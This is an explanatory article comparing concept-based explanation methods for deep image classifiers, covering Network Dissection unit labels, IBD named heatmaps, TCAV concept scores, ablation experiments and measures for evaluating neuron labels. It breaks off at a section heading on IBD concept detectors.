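# Concept-based explanations for deep image classifiers: unit labels, named heatmaps and class-level concept scores compared

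## What is a concept-based explanation, and at which levels can it be given?

A concept-based explanation describes a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of visual properties that people already have names for, such as "bed", "striped" or "wood". The networks discussed here are image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom", "airport" or "shoe shop". A deep classifier learns this task from labelled photographs, and what it learns is stored as millions of numbers without names. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to connect these numbers with something a person can check.

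*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for a photograph of a bedroom. A simple method explains the prediction "bedroom" as a weighted sum over 37 concepts. "Bed" has a weight of +4.2, "coffee table" has −1.5 and "sofa" has −1.3. "Sky" has +1.3, which is harder to make sense of.

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from three methods published in 2017 and 2018, which attach concept names at different levels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names what a single unit inside the network responds to. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (IBD; Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) splits one prediction into named objects and parts, each with its own heatmap. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces Testing with Concept Activation Vectors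 (TCAV), which scores how a concept affects a whole class. All three methods rely on the same few components of the classifier.

### From a photograph to a class score

ResNet-18 is a fairly small, widely used network, and one version of it has learned to classify scenes from Places365, a collection of 1.6 million photographs in 365 scene classes. The bedroom photograph enters this network as a grid of pixels, which a series of convolutional layers transforms. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over its input grid and computes how well each filter's pattern matches at every position. Each filter channel is a unit (many authors say "neuron"). A unit's output for one photograph is an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the unit responds strongly. Bau and colleagues found that the concepts matching units in early layers were mostly colours and textures, with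 more objects and parts in late layers.

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units, each with an activation map of 7 by 7 cells. If one of these units responds to pillows, its map for the bedroom photograph has high values in the cells at the head of the bed and low values elsewhere.

Next comes average pooling. The network replaces each map with the mean of its 49 values, which discards position and leaves one number per unit. With $A_i(x,y)$ for the activation of unit $i$ in cell $(x,y)$, the pooled value is

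$$a_i = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y).$$

For every class $k$ the network also has a class weight vector, which consists of 512 learned weights $w_{k,i}$, and a constant $b_k$. The class score, or logit, is the weighted sum

$$s_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\,a_i + b_k.$$

A positive weight between the pillow unit and "bedroom" means that pillows raise the bedroom score. A unit that responds to bathtubs may have a negative weight for the same class. The network computes 365 such scores, turns them into probabilities with a fixed formula (the softmax), and predicts the class with the highest score.

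The 512 pooled values are also the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer. A direction in this space is a weighted mix of units, for instance 0.6 of one unit plus 0.3 of another minus 0.2 of a third. Multiplying each pooled value by its weight and adding the results gives a single number for how far the photograph lies in that direction. A single unit is the direction with weight 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others, and the class weight vector for "bedroom" is also a direction.

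Directions are useful because a network may not represent a concept in a single unit. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) consider matching single units to concepts often too simple, since networks tend to spread information over many units. They describe weighted directions as the standard today. A direction that represents a concept is a concept vector, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV) in their method.

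### The class activation heatmap and what it leaves out

Pooling discards position, but one can recover it by applying the class weights before taking the average. This is class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced:

$$M_k(x,y) = \sum_i w_{k,i}\,A_i(x,y).$$

A made-up example with two units and two cells shows why this works. The pillow unit has activations 4 and 0 in the two cells, the lamp unit has 0 and 2, and their weights for "bedroom" are 2 and 1. Pooling first gives averages of 2 and 1, and a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Weighting first gives a map with values 8 and 2, whose mean is also 5. Each cell of the map therefore holds its exact share of the class score, apart from the constant. The original formula sums over the cells instead of averaging, which changes only the scale. Stretching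 the map to the size of the photograph and colouring it in produces a heatmap.

These heatmaps often fall on the right objects. On the ImageNet challenge, a network trained on labels that named the object but not its position located objects with a top-5 error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with object positions. The maps also differ by class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. CAM needs a network that ends in average pooling and a single layer of class weights. Grad-CAM, a later variant, replaces the fixed weights with averaged gradients, so it also works for networks with more layers at the end.

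For the bedroom photograph, the heatmap would probably be brightest over the bed. The evidence could still be the bed as an object, the pillows, the wood of the headboard, the pattern of the blanket or simply the colour white, since all of these occupy the same cells. IBD addresses this gap. In the IBD paper, Zhou and colleagues object that heatmaps do not show users which concepts the network has detected. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between where a network is looking and what it is seeing.

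Kim and colleagues also object that a heatmap covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know how much ears matter for the class "cat" has to go through many maps and judge each by eye. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see no consensus on what heatmaps are for. They point out that a highlighted patch of fur may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat".

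### Concepts and the images that define them

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that admits "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". They find four kinds of concept in the literature: attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that an algorithm finds, typical examples or pieces of training images, and fragments of text. Lee and colleagues take a concept to be a notion that natural language can describe, such as an entry in the lexical database WordNet. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues still treated a common definition as an open problem in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (September 2026). They propose a mathematical one, in which a concept is a function that gives every input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

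Network Dissection, IBD and TCAV all use concepts that people define in advance. For these methods, a concept can be defined as a visual property with a name people understand, such as an object, a part, a texture, a material or a colour.

A network's activations contain no words, so a concept's name explains nothing about the network until it is linked to them. Researchers make this link with a probe dataset, which is a set of images with labelled concepts. They run the images through the trained network to see which activations go with which concept. The probe dataset is usually not the one used to train the network. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the choice has depended almost entirely on which datasets have concept labels, and the most common choice is Broden.

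Bau and colleagues built Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, for Network Dissection. It merges five datasets: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Its concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source of the labels | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE | whole image |
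| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | generated | pixels |

The counts in the table add up to 1,376, but the same paper describes the test of a unit as 1,197 segmentation tasks, and Ramaswamy and colleagues refer to over 1,190 concepts. It is therefore fair to say that the methods work with about 1,200 concepts.

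Pixel labels can show whether a unit responds where the concept appears, rather than just somewhere in the same image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, if Pascal-Part marks a black pixel as "left front cat leg", Broden records it as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped words of position such as "left", and kept only labels with at least ten images. They acknowledge that an explanation that relies on Broden cannot include concepts missing from it. TCAV needs no pixel labels. Its user defines a concept with a set of example images, and some of the original experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

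### Three outputs for one bedroom classifier

Network Dissection produces unit labels. It compares where a unit responds across the probe dataset with where each concept occurs, and labels the unit with the concept that overlaps best. Using the ADE part of Broden, Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained the label "plant" for unit 9 of a ResNet-18 scene classifier like the one described above, with an overlap of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a label is not specific to the bedroom photograph. To explain that photograph, a user can pick out the units that add most to the bedroom score and read their labels beside their activation maps. The IBD paper uses Network Dissection this way to explain single images, and compares the results with its own explanations.

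IBD produces named heatmaps for one photograph, each with a percentage. It rewrites the class weight vector as a sum of concept vectors and calculates how much each one adds to the image's score. For a living room, the paper shows wall at 24.8%, sofa at 9.3% and table at 6.25%, along with smaller items and a residual of 40.2%. The residual is the part of the prediction that the named concepts don't explain. The bedroom photograph would give the same kind of list, presumably with "bed" near the top.

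TCAV produces a class-level concept score. It derives a concept vector for "bed" from example images of beds and a set of random images. It then checks, for each of many bedroom photographs, whether a small step in the direction of that vector would raise the bedroom score. A result of 0.9 would mean that the step raises the score for 90% of the photographs.

These outputs differ in scope, which is usually described as local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns a model's behaviour over many inputs. Named heatmaps are local. Kim and colleagues call TCAV global because its score holds for a class as a whole. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead calls explanations of a single class semi-local and reserves "global" for those that do not depend on the class, such as Network Dissection.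 *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, places concept explanations as a group between local and global. Because usage varies, it is safer to state what an explanation is about, such as one prediction or one class.

### Granularity, clarity and specificity

Granularity, as a criterion for comparing the methods, is whether an explanation is about one unit, one image and its regions, or one class.

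Clarity is how easily people recognise the concepts in an explanation and agree on what it means. An explanation in plain words can still be unclear. The 37 concepts in the bedroom example all have everyday or nearly everyday names, yet few readers could say what the whole list means.

Specificity means how narrowly an explanation ties a prediction to one concept, one place and one class. A plain CAM heatmap specifies the place and class but not the concept. A TCAV score for "bed" specifies the concept and class but not the place. A unit label specifies a concept but not a class, because the same unit feeds into all 365 class scores.

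The literature has no agreed definitions of granularity, clarity and specificity. Elisha and colleagues use "granularity" for the difference between asking "why husky?" and asking "why dog?". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) applies the word to the concept set, which may describe whole birds or parts of birds, and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applies it to the choice between raw input features and concepts. In *FADE* (2025), a paper on language models, Puri, Jain and colleagues call a description of a feature clear if another model can use it to write texts that strongly activate the feature. Their "purity" measures whether strong activations occur only for the described concept, which is close to one aspect of specificity. Of the 30 earlier reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues tabulate, two list clarity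 among their criteria and none lists granularity or specificity. In the survey for *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, 44.1% of practitioners said they did not know how to assess the quality of an explanation.

An explanation can be clear and specific but still misrepresent what the network computes. Researchers call accuracy in this respect faithfulness or fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 41 measures, of which 18 directly address faithfulness, more than any other property, and these researchers warn that people cannot judge it by eye. When a heatmap looks strange, the fault may lie with the explanation or the classifier, and the heatmap alone does not show which.

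## How does Network Dissection label single units, and how accurate are the labels?

Network Dissection measures how well a unit's responses overlap with a concept by treating the unit as a segmentation program, meaning software that marks the pixels belonging to a certain object. Bau and colleagues designed the method for any convolutional layer of a trained network. It requires running images through the network but no further training.

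### The labelling procedure

The label for a unit $k$ comes from five steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and store the unit's activation map $A_k(x)$.
2. Collect the values from all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the concept labels by interpolating between the grid cells.
4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary map $M_k(x)$, which is 1 where the activation is at least $T_k$ and 0 elsewhere.
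5. Compare the binary maps with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, which marks the pixels with that label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present. The denominator counts the pixels where at least one of these is true. Both counts are summed across the dataset, so a unit gets one score per concept, not one per image. The sums exclude images without any label from the concept's category. For example, a photograph from the texture collection has no object labels, so it is left out when the concept is an object.

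A unit counts as a detector for a concept if their IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, only the highest-scoring one becomes the unit's label. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that match at least one unit, which they call unique detectors, so ten units labelled "airplane" count once.

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, the concept "pillow" covers 1,000 pixels, and the two share 100. The union is 400 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,300 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,300 = 0.077, almost twice the cut-off. The unit gets the label "pillow" unless another concept scores higher, even though 75% of its active pixels lie outside pillows and it misses 90% of the pillow area.

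The score also depends on how much space a concept takes up. A unit is active on only about 0.5% of the pixels, so it cannot cover a large concept even if it never responds to anything else. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels counted, the best possible IoU is about 0.5/10 = 0.05, and a concept that covers more than 12.5% cannot reach the cut-off. These limits are approximate, because the threshold is computed from the coarse maps of all images, but the IoU from the enlarged maps of only some. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the IoU could reach 1, and a unit can pass with just under 8% of its active pixels inside the concept. So a score of 0.05 can mean near-perfect placement for a large concept but mostly wrong placement for a small one.

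In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried activation thresholds between 0.25% and 4%. With looser thresholds, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. One unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both matched "brown" best. The ceiling on IoU probably explains part of this, since a unit active on 4% of the pixels can reach an IoU of 0.4 with a concept that covers 10%. The researchers kept the tight threshold of 0.5% because it brings out more specific concepts, so a label describes only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses.

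### The original checks with crowd workers and random rotations

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The units came from AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of 205 scene classes. As a baseline, they used phrases from an earlier study in which three people had described the image patches that activated each unit most. Other workers then judged whether these phrases were valid, and units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable.

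For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They voted on whether a phrase described most of these regions, without knowing whether the phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
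| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels were most accurate in conv5, the last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in conv1 to Broden having too few colours and textures to describe most early units well. The journal version breaks the results down by type of concept. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the object labels, compared with 90% of the human phrases for the same units. For textures, the figures were 39% and 96%. Raters accepted Network Dissection's labels more often than the human phrases only for scenes, at 86% against 81%, but this comparison is based on 21 units.

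These percentages exclude the 62 units in conv5 for which people had no valid phrase. If those units are counted as failures, people found the labels descriptive for about 54% of the layer's units. Some rejected labels may be less wrong than the votes suggest. For example, Network Dissection labeled one conv4 unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

An earlier study found that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, which raised doubts about whether it makes sense to label units at all. If so, "pillow unit" would be an arbitrary name for one direction among many. The search could also produce spurious labels, since almost any pattern might match one of the roughly 1,200 concepts.

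Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activation space of conv5. A case with two units shows what a rotation does. Let $p$ be the activation of a pillow unit and $l$ that of a lamp unit. Rotating the space by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$\frac{p+l}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p-l}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

One can recover $p$ and $l$ exactly from the two new values, but $(p+l)/\sqrt{2}$ responds to both pillows and lamps, so neither label fits it well.

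The experiment applied a random rotation to all 256 units and then ran Network Dissection on the new directions. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The network's discriminative power stayed the same, because its later layers can first undo the rotation. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers from scratch, and accuracy on Places365 was 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones.

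Since the random directions went through the same search with the same concepts, chance matches cannot explain most of the unit labels. But the rotated version classifies just as well, so the test doesn't show that a network needs units with clear labels. The number of these units, called detectors, depends on the network's training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, clearly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on single objects, and ResNet had the most among the architectures tested.

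### How much overlap is enough?

Freiesleben (2023) criticizes unit labels in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He finds the IoU cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that the original paper does not justify it. Even the best units shown in that paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, which had the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off for any concept, and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. Up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

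The ceiling makes these numbers look somewhat worse than they are. The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is also well above chance. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, it requires about 8% of the unit's active pixels to lie inside the concept, roughly 15 times the share expected from random placement.

A unit with a low IoU can still be a good indicator of whether an image contains an object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 scene classifier with an updated version of the method. This version used 1,825 concepts, an activation threshold of 1%, and a segmentation model in place of human labels. Unit 150 received the label "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. Its peak activation alone separated ImageNet photographs of airliners and warplanes from those of other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with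 50% for guessing. The network had been trained on labels for scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", with none for airplanes.

Outlining an airplane is harder than detecting one, so a unit's IoU can understate how well it detects airplanes. A unit that responds mainly to something else would also have a low IoU, and the label alone does not distinguish the two cases.

A test that uses only pictures of the labelled concept has a similar weakness. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) uses a different labelling method and counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures that Google Images returns for it activate the unit. By this standard, 32 of 64 units in a late layer had confirmed labels. A unit labelled "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also to 53% of the other pictures. The label is correct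 in the sense that snowy mountains activate the unit, but the unit's activation is only weak evidence that a picture shows a snowy mountain.

### Units that respond to several concepts

Network Dissection gives a unit one label even if several concepts pass the cut-off. In the journal version, one unit of a GoogLeNet scene classifier responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A single label describes them incompletely, so a user who reads only "horse" would have no reason to expect the unit to respond to dogs.

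Several later methods therefore use longer labels. Compositional Explanations, a 2020 extension of Network Dissection, searches for logical formulas such as "cat OR dog" and computes the IoU for the combined mask. An exhaustive search takes a lot of computation because 1,200 concepts form about 1.7 billion ordered triples, even before the choice of logical operators. The usual shortcut is beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial formulas at each step and can therefore miss the best complete one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed the first algorithm that always finds the best formula among those the usual restrictions allow. When the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best.

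Clustered Compositional Explanations divides a unit's activation range into five parts and finds a formula for each, so the label also covers weaker responses. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Longer labels usually fit better but are harder to read.

### What happens when researchers remove a unit

Network Dissection measures only what makes a unit respond, so even a label that fits perfectly doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit. According to Freiesleben, a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing the unit also removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

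Ablation experiments address this by switching units off. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set the weights of one unit at a time to zero and measured accuracy on new images, overall and for each class. In an AlexNet scene classifier, one unit in conv5 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

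Such losses barely change the overall figure because each class makes up only 1/365 of it, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. The largest drop in the layer was 50 points, for the class "waterfall" after the researchers removed a waterfall unit. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. As a control, the researchers removed random directions from the activation space, which caused smaller drops in individual classes.

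Zhou and colleagues then tested how well a unit's overlap with concepts predicts the class that depends on it most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets, using each unit's IoU with every concept as input. On two other AlexNets, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units. Concept overlap therefore helps predict the class, but doesn't identify it for most units. It was also more weakly related to the worst class loss than was class selectivity, which measures how much more a unit responds to one class than to the rest. They infer that units with clear concepts contribute to many classes. This is consistent with the bed unit, which matters for youth hostels as well as bedrooms.

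Removing several units at once has a much larger effect. In their 2020 experiments with VGG-16, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort". The top four were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. The network was tested on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance accuracy is again 50%.

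| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units most important to one class lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the test was repeated for every class, removing a class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The units were ranked on training images and the effect of removing them was measured on other images, to avoid choosing units that seemed important only by luck.

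Freiesleben was not convinced by the 2018 results. He puts the typical loss for a class at around 8% and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would barely affect ResNet's ability to detect airplanes. The ski resort experiment makes it hard to argue that units barely matter to a class, since 20 of 512 units account for most of that class's accuracy. But it doesn't settle his prediction about airplanes, because the researchers chose units by the damage their removal caused and read the labels afterwards. A direct test would remove every unit labelled "airplane" and check whether the network still recognises airplanes.

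A unit label is more useful when combined with an ablation result. Network Dissection can identify a unit that responds to beds, but an ablation is needed to test whether the network misses many bedrooms without that unit.

### Which measures of accuracy are reliable?

Newer labelling methods use their own measures of success, so they are hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 measures into a common form. Across a set of images, each measure compares how strongly the unit responds to each image with whether the labelled concept is present in it.

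One example is a unit that responds to pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the first three. In this example, recall means the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision means the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
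| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IoU gives the correct label, "pet", the highest score, whereas recall scores the overly general "animal" just as high and precision does the same for the overly narrow "dog". In the pillow example above, recall is 100/400 = 0.25 and precision is 100/1,000 = 0.10.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. One randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds random labels until the concept is twice as large, which makes it too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90% of the units, in tests with real vision and language models as well as simulated units. Only five measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall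 curve).

Many popular measures failed, including accuracy, AUC (the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it) and MAD (the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept). They failed mainly because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 1% of the images, wrongly labeling another 1% as having it hardly changes a measure that the remaining 98% dominate.

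These results support the score that Network Dissection uses to assign labels, but not the way its developers validated those labels. Showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a label fits in effect measures only recall, and recall did not fall for any unit when the concept became too general. The 71% for conv5 therefore means that people found the labels compatible with the strongest responses, but they could not have noticed if some labels were far too broad.

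Correlation did better than IoU in a further test of the five measures. The researchers took units whose correct concept was known, such as the output units of a classifier, and checked how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. The researchers suspect that measures like IoU lose information by reducing activations to "on" and "off".

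### A comparison over all activations

The same group then repeated the crowd-worker test with correlation as the measure. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), workers marked whether a concept was present in images from a unit's whole activation range, not just the top. Doing this for every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for one unit and one label. The researchers reduced the cost to $0.72 by showing only 90 images per label, chosen for how much they affect the correlation, and by correcting statistically for workers' mistakes, which made up 13% of answers in a trial run.

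The test covered 100 units each from two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Five methods supplied one label per unit:

| Method | How it finds a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits concepts to the unit's full range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches images to words with CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space | 0.16 |
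| MAIA | lets a language model inspect, generate and edit images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | searches the dataset's class labels for the highest AUC | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | has models caption and summarise the top images | 0.12 |

Linear Explanations came first on both networks, even though this test limited it to one concept per unit. Oikarinen and colleagues believe that it benefits from fitting all activations, while methods that use only the top-activating images produce labels that are too specific. The language-model methods described some units very well and others poorly. For cost and practical reasons, the test used GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B for Describe-and-Dissect. Both models are far behind today's best, so the ranking may differ with current ones.

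All five correlations are low. A correlation of 0.19 means that the concept's presence accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Workers' errors lower the figure, and a yes-or-no concept cannot fully match a graded response. Even so, a label of one or two words leaves most of a unit's behaviour undescribed, including its responses to images that a test with top images leaves out.

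Network Dissection did not pass the automated pre-selection for the crowd-worker test. The image-text model SigLIP judged which images contained a concept, and Network Dissection's labels reached a correlation of 0.12 on the ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the ViT, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for Linear Explanations with a single concept. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Network Dissection, because labels depend on the probe dataset and Broden lacks the animal species that late units of an ImageNet network respond to. The ViT units also have no activation map, so the researchers had to fill in the same value at every position. They say that Network Dissection might do better on scene classifiers or in earlier layers.

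Longer labels also scored higher in the pre-selection. On the ResNet-50, Compositional Explanations reached 0.14 with formulas of three concepts, only slightly more than Network Dissection's 0.12. On the ViT, the correlation for Linear Explanations rose from 0.30 to 0.35 when its labels averaged 1.8 concepts instead of one.

### Labels from outside a fixed list

A unit might detect "the corner of a room", an example from the journal version, but Broden has no such concept. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels outside a fixed list. It starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. The language model receives these names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then generates five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the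 concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general term for the top three concepts, and the unit gets the highest-scoring label.

One unit started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels were not on the initial list. The researchers also edited photographs to remove the object named by a unit's label. When they removed a steam train or a volcano, the activation of the corresponding unit fell to almost zero. This is good evidence that the unit responds to the object and not to its surroundings, although the editing sometimes failed or left traces. Measuring what the unit contributes to a class would still require ablating the unit itself.

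LINE achieved an average AUC of 0.95 on generated images, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that AUC fails the sanity checks and that LINE may have an advantage because it uses the same image generator as the test, so they also measured correlation on real photographs. LINE's average correlation was about twice that of CLIP-Dissect and slightly above that of Describe-and-Dissect, but Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation on the two scene classifiers. LINE also tends to refine its labels in a single direction, so it may describe one concept of a polysemantic unit well and miss the others.

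Another common error occurs when things appear together in images. If most of a unit's top images show a cat in a box, the label could be "cat" or "carton". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, resolve this by matching each top image with a counterexample, the most similar image among those to which the unit responds less than average. If the counterexamples show cats without boxes, the unit probably responds to the box.

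They use the pairs twice. A vision-language model sees both sets of images and suggests labels for what only the activating ones have in common. To choose among the candidates, the method represents each image as a vector of length 1 in the CLIP space and removes what the two images share:

$$v = \phi^{+} - \gamma\,\langle \phi^{+}, \phi^{-}\rangle\,\phi^{-}$$

Here $\phi^{+}$ is the vector of the activating image, $\phi^{-}$ is that of the counterexample, $\langle \phi^{+}, \phi^{-}\rangle$ is their similarity, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. In a simplified space with one axis for webs and one for spiders, the activating image might be (0.6, 0.8) and the counterexample, a spider without a web, (0, 1). Their similarity is 0.8. Before the correction, "spider" fits best. With $\gamma = 1$, the correction gives (0.6, 0), and "spider web" fits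 best. In a real case of this kind, the method gave the label "spider web", while other methods gave "spider" or "garden spider".

A correction that is too strong removes part of the concept itself. For a feature that responds to elephants, the counterexamples were other animals in the same habitat. The method subtracted most of the animal part of the concept, so it chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

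Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures of each label and measured the unit's average activation on them as a percentage of its maximum. For ResNet-50 units and a fixed list of labels, their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, reached 34%, while CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations both reached 31%. Adding labels suggested from image pairs raised Contrastive Semantic Projection to 41%. Even with these labels, it had a lower correlation over real images than Linear Explanations, 0.26 against 0.28. Contrastive Semantic Projection therefore seems better at naming what activates a unit most, and Linear Explanations at describing the unit's full range of activations.

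### From units to sparse autoencoder features

Better search cannot produce a short label for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Bouanani and colleagues cite an earlier method, FALCON, for which only about 20% of units met the criteria for a concise description. Many researchers now label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many features, with only a few active for any one image. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so it can combine the activations of many units. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

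The same methods can label both units and features, and Bouanani and colleagues tested both kinds of label. With their own method and the fixed list of labels, the pictures generated for a label reached 57% of the maximum activation for features of a "top-k" autoencoder, which limits how many features can be active at once. For features of a standard sparse autoencoder, they reached 35%, about the same as for ordinary units in ResNet-50 (34%) and ResNet-101 (37%). The comparison is rough because the autoencoders worked on a different network from the ResNets, but it suggests that using features instead of units does not guarantee more accurate labels.

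Features also make evaluation harder, because each one is active for few images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures such as AUC and accuracy are unreliable in this situation.

In a medical test, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 autoencoder features of a model for skin images. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. The counterexamples had the same look, so Contrastive Semantic Projection ruled out that label and chose "longitudinal nail streaks". But at full strength, the method did worse on average than CLIP-Dissect, because the activating images and their counterexamples were nearly identical and subtracting the counterexamples removed useful information. At half strength, and with labels suggested from image pairs, it had the highest average correlation of all the methods, 0.25.

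## How does Interpretable Basis Decomposition explain one image with named heatmaps?

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) starts from the class score of one image, whereas Network Dissection starts from a unit. To split this score into named heatmaps, Zhou and colleagues needed a direction in activation space for every concept and a way to rewrite each class weight vector in terms of these directions.

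### Training a detector for each concept

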